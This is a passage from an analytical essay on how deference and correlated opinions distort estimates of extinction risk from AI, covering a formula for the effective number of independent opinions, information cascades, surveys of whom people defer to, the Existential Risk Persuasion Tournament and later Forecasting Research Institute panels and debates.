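Ngo made a stronger argument when he warned about comparing people's stated probabilities. Some people publish independent impressions, while others publish all-things-considered estimates, which tend to look more moderate because they include other people's views. A reader who rewards moderation will therefore favour those who defer most. He feared a cycle of people "deferring to people who are deferring to people", in which original thinkers lose their influence.

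Ngo and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, discussed at length how much the exact probability matters. Shah gave the example of work to prevent pandemics that could cause human extinction. Such work saves humanity only if AI does not destroy it anyway. Someone who puts the probability of doom from AI at 99.99% should therefore divide the value of the work by 10,000, while someone who puts it below 50% should divide by less than two. Shah had heard second-hand that 99.99% was Yudkowsky's view.

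Ngo answered that nobody needs to copy Yudkowsky's probabilities. Suppose Yudkowsky gives a 90% chance that the main claims behind his research are right, and Ngo gives 10%. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, combine the result, at 30% weight, with his own estimate, and arrive at about 20%. That doubles his estimate, but he thought a factor of two rarely changes a grant decision in such an uncertain field. A doubling matters a lot for P(doom), though, since it would take a moderate effective altruist from 5% to Sempere's 10%.

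A month later, Ngo (2022) developed this into a general method in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*. A person who can't combine several outlooks into one should ask what each recommends, and defer to that advice instead of to their probabilities. This could help a donor who wants to divide money among projects. It helps much less if someone wants to know how likely extinction is, and even the donor has to decide how much weight each outlook deserves. As Shah pointed out, cutting an outlook's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 redirects a fifth of the money.

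### How many opinions a hundred people have

Garfinkel also worried about indirect influence. If Yudkowsky persuades one researcher, who then persuades three more, a survey will record five high estimates that share any error of his. A simple formula gives the number of independent opinions they are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of opinions and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. When r is 0, you can't predict one person's error from another's, and when r is 1, everyone makes the same error.

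The formula comes from asking how wrong an average is likely to be. Let σ² be the variance of one person's error, which is its average squared size. Averaging n correlated opinions gives an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and averaging m independent ones gives σ²/m. The two are equal when m is the effective number above. The table shows how it changes:

| Number of opinions | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
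|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of r, the effective number of independent opinions never exceeds 1/r, however many people join. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also derives this limit. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) explains that this is because adding experts shrinks the part of the error unique to each person but not the part they share. At a correlation of 0.1, going from 100 people to 1,000 adds less than one independent opinion.

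Survey statisticians were using the same correction long before anyone applied it to AI. People who live on one street tend to give similar answers, so interviewing 20 of them reveals less about a country than interviewing 20 people chosen at random. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the correction to the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. For expert judgement the standard source is Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, who showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. A 1991 article on their result has the apt title *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*

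Suppose 100 people's estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 average 20%, when averaged on the scale of odds, and each person's odds are typically wrong by a factor of five. If their errors are independent, the average odds are typically wrong by a factor of only 1.2, giving a range of about 18% to 23%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3.1 and the range is 7% to 44%.

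The range widens in both directions, which gives a reader whose independent impression is 3% a reason to move less far towards 20%.

The formula depends on strong assumptions. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) lists the usual ones: errors follow a bell curve and average zero, every expert is equally accurate, and every pair of experts has the same correlation. The assumption that errors average zero is the most doubtful here. If only people with high estimates join a field, their errors will average above zero, and polling more of them will make the average estimate more precise without removing this bias. The effective number does not measure the bias, so the selection of people needs a separate correction.

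Nobody knows the value of r for estimates of AI doom. Measuring it would require the same people's forecasts on many similar questions with known answers, and human extinction can happen only once. Nor can r be inferred from the spread of their estimates. A shared error shifts every estimate by the same amount and leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so 100 widely differing estimates may still all be far too high or far too low.

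Shorter-term forecasts about AI, such as those of test scores or the dates of new abilities, would allow a rough measurement of how correlated people's errors are. But people could make independent errors about next year's test scores and still share one mistaken assumption about whether anyone can control a superhuman machine.

### How one person's estimate comes back as many

People's estimates can also become correlated just because they talk to one another. Suppose ten people form independent impressions of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. One arrives at 40% and the other nine at 10%, so the average is 13%. They announce their estimates one at a time. Each person averages their own impression with the estimates they have heard, wrongly assuming that the earlier speakers were giving independent impressions.

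If the person at 40% speaks first, the second averages 40% and 10% and says 25%. The third averages 40%, 25% and 10% and also says 25%. The fourth averages 40%, 25%, 25% and 10%, which again gives 25%, and so does everyone after that. The order of speaking makes a great difference:

| Who speaks when | Estimates announced | Average announced |
|---|---|---|
| The 40% person first | 40%, then 25% nine times | 26.5% |
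| The 40% person last | 10% nine times, then 13% | 10.3% |
| Everyone gives an independent impression | 40% once, 10% nine times | 13% |

In the first row, the opening speaker's impression makes up half of every later estimate, when it should make up a tenth. This happens because each listener counts that impression again every time someone else repeats part of it, even if nobody is dishonest or unusually suggestible. A newcomer would hear nine people agree on 25%, although none of the ten arrived at that figure alone.

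Engineers who design sensor networks have the same problem. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) explains that an estimate can travel around a network and return, as part of another estimate, to the device that produced it. If the device treats it as new information, its updated estimate will be overconfident.

A related effect, the information cascade, can occur even when everyone reasons correctly. Suppose people must say in turn whether a claim is true, and each has a private clue that is right two-thirds of the time. If the first two both say "true", the third should too, even if her own clue suggests otherwise, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so their answers add no information. If people follow their own clues whenever the earlier answers are evenly split, a cascade forms on the wrong answer one time in five. A majority vote of 100 people who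 each reported their own clue would almost never be wrong.

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, the user Emrik quoted a 1997 laboratory study by the economists Anderson and Holt, who found that information cascades developed consistently. Some began with misleading early clues, and better clues that came later did not break them.

Information cascades are most likely when people can see others' choices but not their reasons. The idea applies better to career decisions than to published estimates of P(doom), because a numerical estimate shows more about a person's beliefs than a yes-or-no choice does. A student who sees several able friends leave other careers for AI safety may follow them despite her own doubts, and the next student then sees one more example.

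Emrik pointed out that people who hear technical arguments for expecting powerful AI soon may think they are judging the arguments when they are really trusting the speaker. Sam Clarke, who wrote the post under discussion, admitted to doing this "loads".

### Whom people say they follow

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who discuss AI timelines (forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive) had worked out their own view. Clarke suggested that all the community's knowledge might come from about ten people, with everyone else repeating them, and thought discussions of P(doom) could have the same problem.

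One reader recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon reach a certain ability. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. He questioned some of those people, who had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The dozen opinions all came from one person, but Hassabis was right, and AI reached that ability about a year later.

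In October 2022, Clarke surveyed 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong about whom they follow on AI timelines (Clarke 2023, *Deference on AI timelines*). Respondents most often named themselves, meaning their independent impressions, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy who had written a long report on timelines. Both were at least twice as common as any other answer. The next most common answers were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for expecting powerful AI early.

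Yudkowsky was therefore influential but far from dominant, at least on timelines. Respondents might have relied on him more when estimating the danger itself, but the survey didn't ask about that. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano, also popular sources, in one cluster because their views depend on similar assumptions, so someone who defers to all three may be relying on one line of reasoning.

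The frequent answer "myself" probably overstates independence. Clarke suggested that people with their own views were more eager to respond because having such views is "cool", and one reader thought the results might show only whom people claim to follow. Another reader said that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates strongly affected even the views that felt like their own. Respondents chose to take part, and they were asked to name the three people they relied on most but not how much weight they gave each, so the survey cannot be used to calculate r.

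Other evidence is less systematic. *Deference Culture in EA* reports frequent conversations with committed effective altruists who still defer to others on which cause or career to choose, without having investigated the question. People can also move away from a view because of who holds it. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller complained that AI safety researchers tend to dismiss known critics such as Gary Marcus, and that some might become more confident in a claim simply because Marcus had denied it.

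Clarke advised people to name the person they are deferring to, which could recover a lot of information. Suppose 100 people have each copied one of ten original thinkers, whose own errors are independent. A simple average of the 100 opinions is worth ten independent opinions if each thinker accounts for ten of them, but only 1.2 if one thinker accounts for 91 and the other nine for one each. A reader who knows who copied whom can count each thinker once and recover the equivalent of ten independent opinions.

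*Tools for deferring gracefully* adds that people should separate their own contributions from what they have borrowed. A person might say that their estimate is Cotra's, lowered because they expect a shortage of computer chips. Someone collecting opinions could then count Cotra once and treat the point about chips as new.

### Deferring at a discount

The 80,000 Hours employee who told Sempere's readers that existential risk from AI this century was near 5% had found the worried experts' arguments quite persuasive. The employee first arrived at a lower but still fairly high probability, then reduced it to near 5% because of concerns like Sempere's. The employee therefore doubted that the essay should change the minds of moderate people, who might already have made the same correction.

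This is reasonable for one person, but, as the employee recognised, it gives experts an incentive to exaggerate if they know that moderate readers will discount what they say. Suppose a reader whose own impression is 2% gives an expert's estimate a quarter of the weight. An expert who honestly says 50% moves the reader to 14%. To move the reader to 20%, the expert would have to say 74%.

If the reader suspects exaggeration and halves the weight given to each expert's estimate, the exaggerating expert's 74% moves the reader only to 11%, and an honest expert's 50% moves the reader to 8%. Honest experts lose influence because others might exaggerate, which gives them a stronger reason to exaggerate too. Another commenter accepted that such an incentive could exist but saw no sign of people acting on it. Worried experts also risk their reputations by naming extreme figures, which would discourage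 most of them.

A discount also has to account for any adjustments the expert has made. Someone who halves every high estimate will correct twice for selection and overconfidence if the expert has already allowed for them. Asking experts for their independent impressions and then applying a single discount would help avoid this.

The 5% estimates can lead to double counting. The employee's figure already partly reflects the more worried experts' views, so an outsider who averages it with those experts' estimates counts their views twice. Citing the figure as a neutral observer's verdict is a similar mistake.

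One of Sempere's readers suspected that 5% often means only "can't rule it out". If so, 50 people who say 5% may agree that extinction is possible without having judged it likelier than one in a thousand. Interviewers could check by asking them to choose between 1 in 20, 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000, and to explain why they rejected the other two. People who had worked out an estimate should be able to answer, but those using 5% as a polite way of taking the subject seriously would probably struggle.

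### Followers who can notice mistakes

Philosophers disagree about how much a follower's agreement should count. Thomas Kelly has stressed that the number of people who hold a view matters little unless they reached it independently. In the extreme version of this position, a leader and 100 disciples would count as one opinion.

Jennifer Lackey replied in 2013 that the extreme version goes too far, because people can depend on a source and still think for themselves. A follower may check whether the leader is reliable on the subject, look for contrary evidence, and be ready to change her mind, in which case her agreement shows that she found nothing seriously wrong.

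Suppose a follower accepts a leader's claim 95% of the time if it is true and 70% of the time if it is false, because she notices the error in a false claim 30% of the time. Her agreement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. Agreement from ten followers who check separately would multiply the odds by about 21. If all ten rely on the same published rebuttal and check nothing else, their agreement is little more evidence than one follower's. A follower who would never notice an error adds no evidence.

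Zach Barnett proposed in 2019 that the evidential value of someone's agreement depends on whether an observer could have predicted it in advance. If she was certain to agree whatever the truth was, her agreement adds no further evidence. On this view, admirers who became more alarmed after reading the "dignity" post add very little to Yudkowsky's own opinion, because the post contained few arguments they could check. Karnofsky adds more, because few people would have predicted that such a public critic of the case would come to take it seriously.

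In the example of the leader's claim, about 5 of every 100 followers would reject the claim if it were true, and about 30 would if it were false. A survey can detect that difference only if the followers who reject the claim stay in the field.

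## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its later accuracy results

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It paid people from outside AI safety to estimate the risks of a global catastrophe, covering AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The tournament brought together experts on these subjects and superforecasters, who have records of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments on short-range questions.

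The tournament had 169 participants, evidently 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Hadshar, in a summary written with the Institute, gives the two counts the other way round, but the same summary has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if there were only 80.

### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, explained the design in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 2024). Each participant first gave forecasts and reasons in private. Participants then joined teams of either superforecasters or experts from all fields, and could revise their forecasts. Next the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other. In the last stage, each team read the other teams' forecasts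 and could revise again. Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation.

The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants voted for the teammates who gave the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. The Institute also set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030.

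A bonus due in 2100 would not motivate forecasters in 2022, so for distant dates the Institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other superforecasters and experts will say. The Institute had some evidence that this works. In an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, those paid to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as those paid for accuracy, and both groups beat people with no incentive. But the questions in that experiment were all short-range.

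Hadshar describes the long-range forecasts as incentivised, but according to Karger, the headline estimates come from a separate question about each participant's own belief, with no reward for accuracy.

### What the participants estimated

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Neither definition covers a future in which people survive but lose control to AI. These are the median estimates for 2100, with the figures for any cause taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*:

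| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' odds divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% (AI experts) | 6.3 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) | 8.1 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% (all experts) | 2.5 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% (all experts) | 6.3 |

The last row is easy to mistake for an estimate about AI, as Karger himself did later in the interview when he gave 6% and 1% as the two groups' figures for extinction from AI.

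To explain the whole gap over extinction from AI, selection and deference would have to multiply the experts' odds by about eight. That is a large distortion, but the experts' 3% is a moderate estimate, and going from 3% to 80% would multiply the odds by a further 129. The tournament can therefore help test whether moderate estimates are inflated, but it provides little evidence about how anyone arrives at 80%.

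Months of argument changed few minds. In the private first stage, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end the medians were 3% and 0.38%, which still left a wide gap. The experts' estimate might have halved because hearing from sceptics corrected the effect of one-sided reading, which had roughly doubled it. Karger was wary of reading much into the change, because the news at the time could have reassured the experts and many of them dropped out along the way.

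Some of the arguments were about whether to defer to other people's estimates. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord that puts existential risk from AI over the following century at 10%. A superforecaster replied that this was one random philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Even the private estimates were not fully independent, since participants received background material. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum counted seven earlier estimates in the material on AI, four of them 5%.

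The Institute also asked several hundred members of the public, who gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. It then showed the same people the true probabilities of some rare events, such as deaths from lightning, and asked again. Their median fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million. Some people had picked the lowest number available, so the second answer may be no better than the first. Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and would probably have changed their answers less, but the Institute had not tested this. The eightfold gap between those two groups is small compared with how much the change of wording shifted the public's median.

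### Who the experts were

The Institute wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks, and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Analysts used publications and work history to judge who counted as an expert. Karger called the result a "convenience sample" and said the experts were more closely tied to effective altruism, and perhaps younger, than people might expect.

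According to the Institute's report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attending one meetup doesn't make anyone a committed member, and the share among AI experts could be higher or lower because the 42% covers experts in every field. But 42% is far above what a random sample of AI researchers would give. The recruitment notice appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally", and carried an endorsement from William MacAskill, the movement's co-founder.

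Forum readers disagreed about what sort of people the AI experts were. One argued that AI safety workers have money and status to gain from exaggerating the danger, and that people who overestimate it are more likely to join the field. Another replied that the tournament had not recruited AI safety workers, and that many of its AI experts seemed to have thought about extinction little more than the average AI researcher. The second reader later added a note that they were less sure of this.

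The evidence suggests that the experts were a mixed group. Given the recruitment methods and the 42%, they probably weren't typical AI researchers. But their median was 3%, so it is equally unlikely that most of them resembled the AI safety leaders who gave 25% in February 2026, even though the leaders' question also covered permanent disempowerment. Selection could also have lowered the experts' estimates. Karger suspected that some of the most alarmed people were too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend months forecasting them, but he wasn't very concerned because the results resembled those of earlier expert surveys.

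The nuclear forecasts help test how much effective altruism contributed to the gap over AI. Nuclear experts put extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.55%, while superforecasters put it at 0.074%, a sevenfold difference that nearly matches the one over AI. Effective altruists tend to rate nuclear extinction as unlikely. Ord gave nuclear war a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, a category broader than extinction, over a similar period. The community's influence should therefore have lowered the nuclear experts' estimates. Specialists may give high estimates for the danger they study because worried people choose to specialise in it, or because they know more about it. Only about ten nuclear experts took part, so the comparison is rough.

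The two groups did agree about extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is a long historical record. Both put the risk at about 0.004%. Karger concluded that the experts weren't simply worse at handling small probabilities.

Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Part of the disagreement over AI may therefore come from general beliefs about how fragile civilisation is, which people could have held long before they read anything about AI.

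### How superforecasters are selected

Superforecasters are outsiders to AI safety, but they are also a selected group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that they earn the title through high accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and that research has found their accuracy persists over several years. The questions are typically about who will win a foreign election or what the price of gold will be, usually within two years. Philip Tetlock, who led much of this research and helped run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, has doubted whether much longer forecasts are useful.

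Questions like these could favour people who trust base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Suppose cautious forecasters give every dramatic change a 2% chance and bold forecasters give it 10%. As long as 2% of such changes happen, the cautious forecasters score better and become superforecasters. If a new technology then raised the true rate to 20%, the bold forecasters would be more accurate, but few of them would be in the group. The superforecasters would be poorly placed to judge the new situation, even though they had earned their reputation through accurate forecasts.

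A forecaster who becomes convinced that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe also has a good reason to leave the pool and work on the problem, which would lower the average estimate among those who remain. But three superforecasters told Karger that they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, and their absence probably raised the superforecasters' median slightly.

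Forecasters outside this pool who have good records often give higher figures. Samotsvety, for example, put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9%, about five times the superforecasters' estimate. A reader of the Institute's announcement noticed that Samotsvety, Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford had all done well in a recent forecasting contest and were all more worried about AI than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that its members share a community.

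Hadshar reports that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks themselves, which seems to favour the low estimates. In the top fifth of each group, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088% and AI experts put it at 0.24%, though there were only five such experts. Superforecasters did better than experts at this task only because they predicted one another more accurately. They are a small group who have spent years discussing forecasts together, so familiarity could explain their success just as well as good judgement could.

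*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. People who mostly talk to others who share their concern would be likely to make this mistake, but so might anyone who finds an argument convincing and expects it to convince others.

### The first 38 answers

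By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, so the results give little reason to trust one group over another. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public.

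Neither group was impressive in absolute terms. The average participant failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, or another that current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that duly failed to happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so a good part of the participants' errors must have been independent. On AI, however, both groups erred in the same direction. Four questions asked about AI's performance on tests:

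| AI result | Probability superforecasters gave | Probability experts gave |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

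AI did better than expected on all four tests largely because language models improved faster than expected, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Any one result favours the experts by a factor of only two to four. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour them by about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent.

Experts seem to have underestimated AI progress, though by less than superforecasters did. The experts' greater accuracy may also reflect a general tendency to expect rapid change, which made them less accurate on climate technology. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Experts also underestimated the cost of green hydrogen by more than superforecasters did.

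The Institute then checked whether participants' accuracy correlated with their estimates of risk in 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-range risk, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose skill has a true correlation of 0.3 with giving lower risk estimates, but only a fifth of the variation in people's scores comes from skill and the rest from luck. The observed correlation would then be about 0.13 (0.3 × √0.2), too small to distinguish from zero with 169 people. Luck could equally hide a link between skill and higher risk estimates.

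The accuracy scores could also show little difference between the groups, because Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They suggest that people look for evidence to confirm their views when the answer is unlikely to embarrass them. That explanation could apply to confident optimists as much as to pessimists. Karger offered a more charitable explanation in the interview. The early part of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, so people who disagree about where AI will end up could still agree about the next two years. Some questions will be answered in 2030, which will help, but the answers won't show who is right about extinction.

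### Whether the outsiders' low estimates expose a bias

The tournament seemed to give critics of high estimates a strong argument. Capable people with no career in AI safety spent months on the subject, heard from experts and still put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. One might reasonably infer that the experts' higher figure was partly due to the influence of the people around them.

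That conclusion assumes that superforecasters are the better judges, and the main reason to think so was their accuracy record. On the first 38 questions, they were no more accurate than the experts overall and less accurate on AI. The gap between the two groups' estimates now shows only that at least one group is badly wrong. The experts' ties to effective altruism are still a reason to suspect selection, but that suspicion has to be based on how the Institute recruited them, not on the superforecasters' disagreement with them.

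The experts have not won the argument either, because predicting a test score is different from predicting whether people will keep control of AI. Combining the two groups' medians for extinction by 2100 on the odds scale, with three-quarters of the weight on superforecasters, gives about 0.6%. Equal weights give 1.1%, and three-quarters on the experts gives 1.8%. Switching the larger weight from superforecasters to experts therefore only triples the estimate. Karger warned that the truth need not lie between the two groups' estimates.

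The tournament weakens the reply that sceptics would be persuaded if they engaged with the arguments. The superforecasters heard much more of the case than most sceptics do, and few changed their minds. How closely they listened is less certain. One participant recalled that teammates were mostly anonymous usernames and that feedback often took more than a week, by which time the participant had forgotten the details. Karger saw some excellent exchanges and others that "felt like two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In response to such complaints, the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from the two camps for a longer discussion of AI alone.

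### Forecasts from 2026

The tournament's forecasts stopped in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's results from April and May 2026.

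The panel estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

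These dates are easy to misread because they are conditional on AGI arriving this century. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't, experts give AGI even odds of existing by the late 2050s. They were also forecasting what a panel will agree on, not directly when the technology will exist. The Institute had already revised *Introducing LEAP* after a critic pointed out an error in how it reported a question of this kind.

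Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's future importance more than experts did. On a ten-point scale of how important AI would be by 2040, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

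The outsiders have therefore adopted the insiders' view of the pace of progress, and on some questions they expect even faster progress. If their low estimates of extinction risk in 2022 came mainly from expecting slow progress, those estimates should now be much higher. Answers that participants gave after the tournament suggest the size of the increase. Superforecasters who put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% raised this to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070, and AI experts went from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the two groups' odds fell only from about nine to six, so disagreement about timing explains a small part of the gap between their estimates for 2100. Their estimates for extinction by 2200, again assuming AGI by 2070, were much closer, at 3% for superforecasters and 7% for AI experts.

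The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer estimates from the panel's survey of May and June 2026. The survey used the tournament's threshold of more than 10% of people dying within five years. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100 a 2% chance if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. An overall estimate should lie between these figures, below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022. That would fit the suspicion that the earlier sample was unusually worried. But the Institute recruited the two groups differently, and much changed in AI safety and regulation between the surveys, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from selection.

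Superforecasters are now more worried than experts about smaller disasters. Their median probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. A general reluctance to believe that AI can do serious harm is therefore unlikely to explain the low extinction estimates superforecasters gave in 2022.

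## Studies in which sceptics and the public hear the arguments

If people give high estimates of AI risk because they have studied the arguments, others who study them should move towards those estimates too. Trammell's model of who keeps listening predicts that most would not. Researchers have since presented the arguments to sceptical forecasters, members of the American public and AI researchers.

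### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up the 2022 tournament by paying 22 people to discuss only AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in 2024, and a journal version appeared in 2025.

The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the Institute expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million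 years. A future in which people lived comfortably under AI control would not count.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also questioned AI risk specialists in three one-hour sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, and each had to summarise the other's view.

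These are the estimates for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five sceptics raised theirs, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typo.

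Even this small convergence had little to do with the discussion. Three of the six who became less worried attributed the change to governments and the public responding more strongly to recent AI progress than they had expected. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had come to think an AI takeover might leave people alive, and one gave no reason.

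Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main explanation either. At the end, participants wrote down the best three arguments for each side, and each camp's account of the other's position mostly matched what the other camp had written. But a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the argument that survival also requires many things to go right. This is the direct reply to the sceptics' leading argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. The sceptics may have understood most of the case without absorbing the answer to their main objection.

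### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 questions that might change people's estimates, most of them answerable by 2030. They made quick forecasts on 33 and detailed ones on four. One of the most decisive was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

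That is only about 5% of the disagreement, partly for a mathematical reason that Rosenberg and colleagues point out. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that raises it to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. The same limit applies to hearing arguments, so if the sceptics' starting estimates were reasonable, we should expect no more than about one of the 11 to finish at ten times their original figure. The sceptics should therefore have predicted that their estimates would barely change, but the result would surprise anyone who thinks the case persuades every careful reader.

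The camps also cared about different evidence. The concerned group's most informative questions were mostly about alignment research. The sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. They gave little weight to theory alone but said demonstrations would change their views.

Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though they may just be conforming. In either case, estimates within each group would tend to move together, so a later shift by all 11 sceptics could be much weaker evidence than 11 independent shifts.

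### The disagreements that remained

The size of the gap depended heavily on the event and the deadline:

| Event caused by AI | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 210 |
| Death of more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 |
| Extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |

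The last row shows that the sceptics were not complacent about AI in general, and several called their own estimates worryingly high. But it covers much milder outcomes than the first row, including widespread unhappiness, so it doesn't show that the groups agree about extinction.

The two groups also gave similar odds that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. If selection or deference distorted the concerned group's estimates, it probably did so mainly through beliefs about how quickly capable AI leads to loss of control and how deadly that would be.

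Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to beliefs that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

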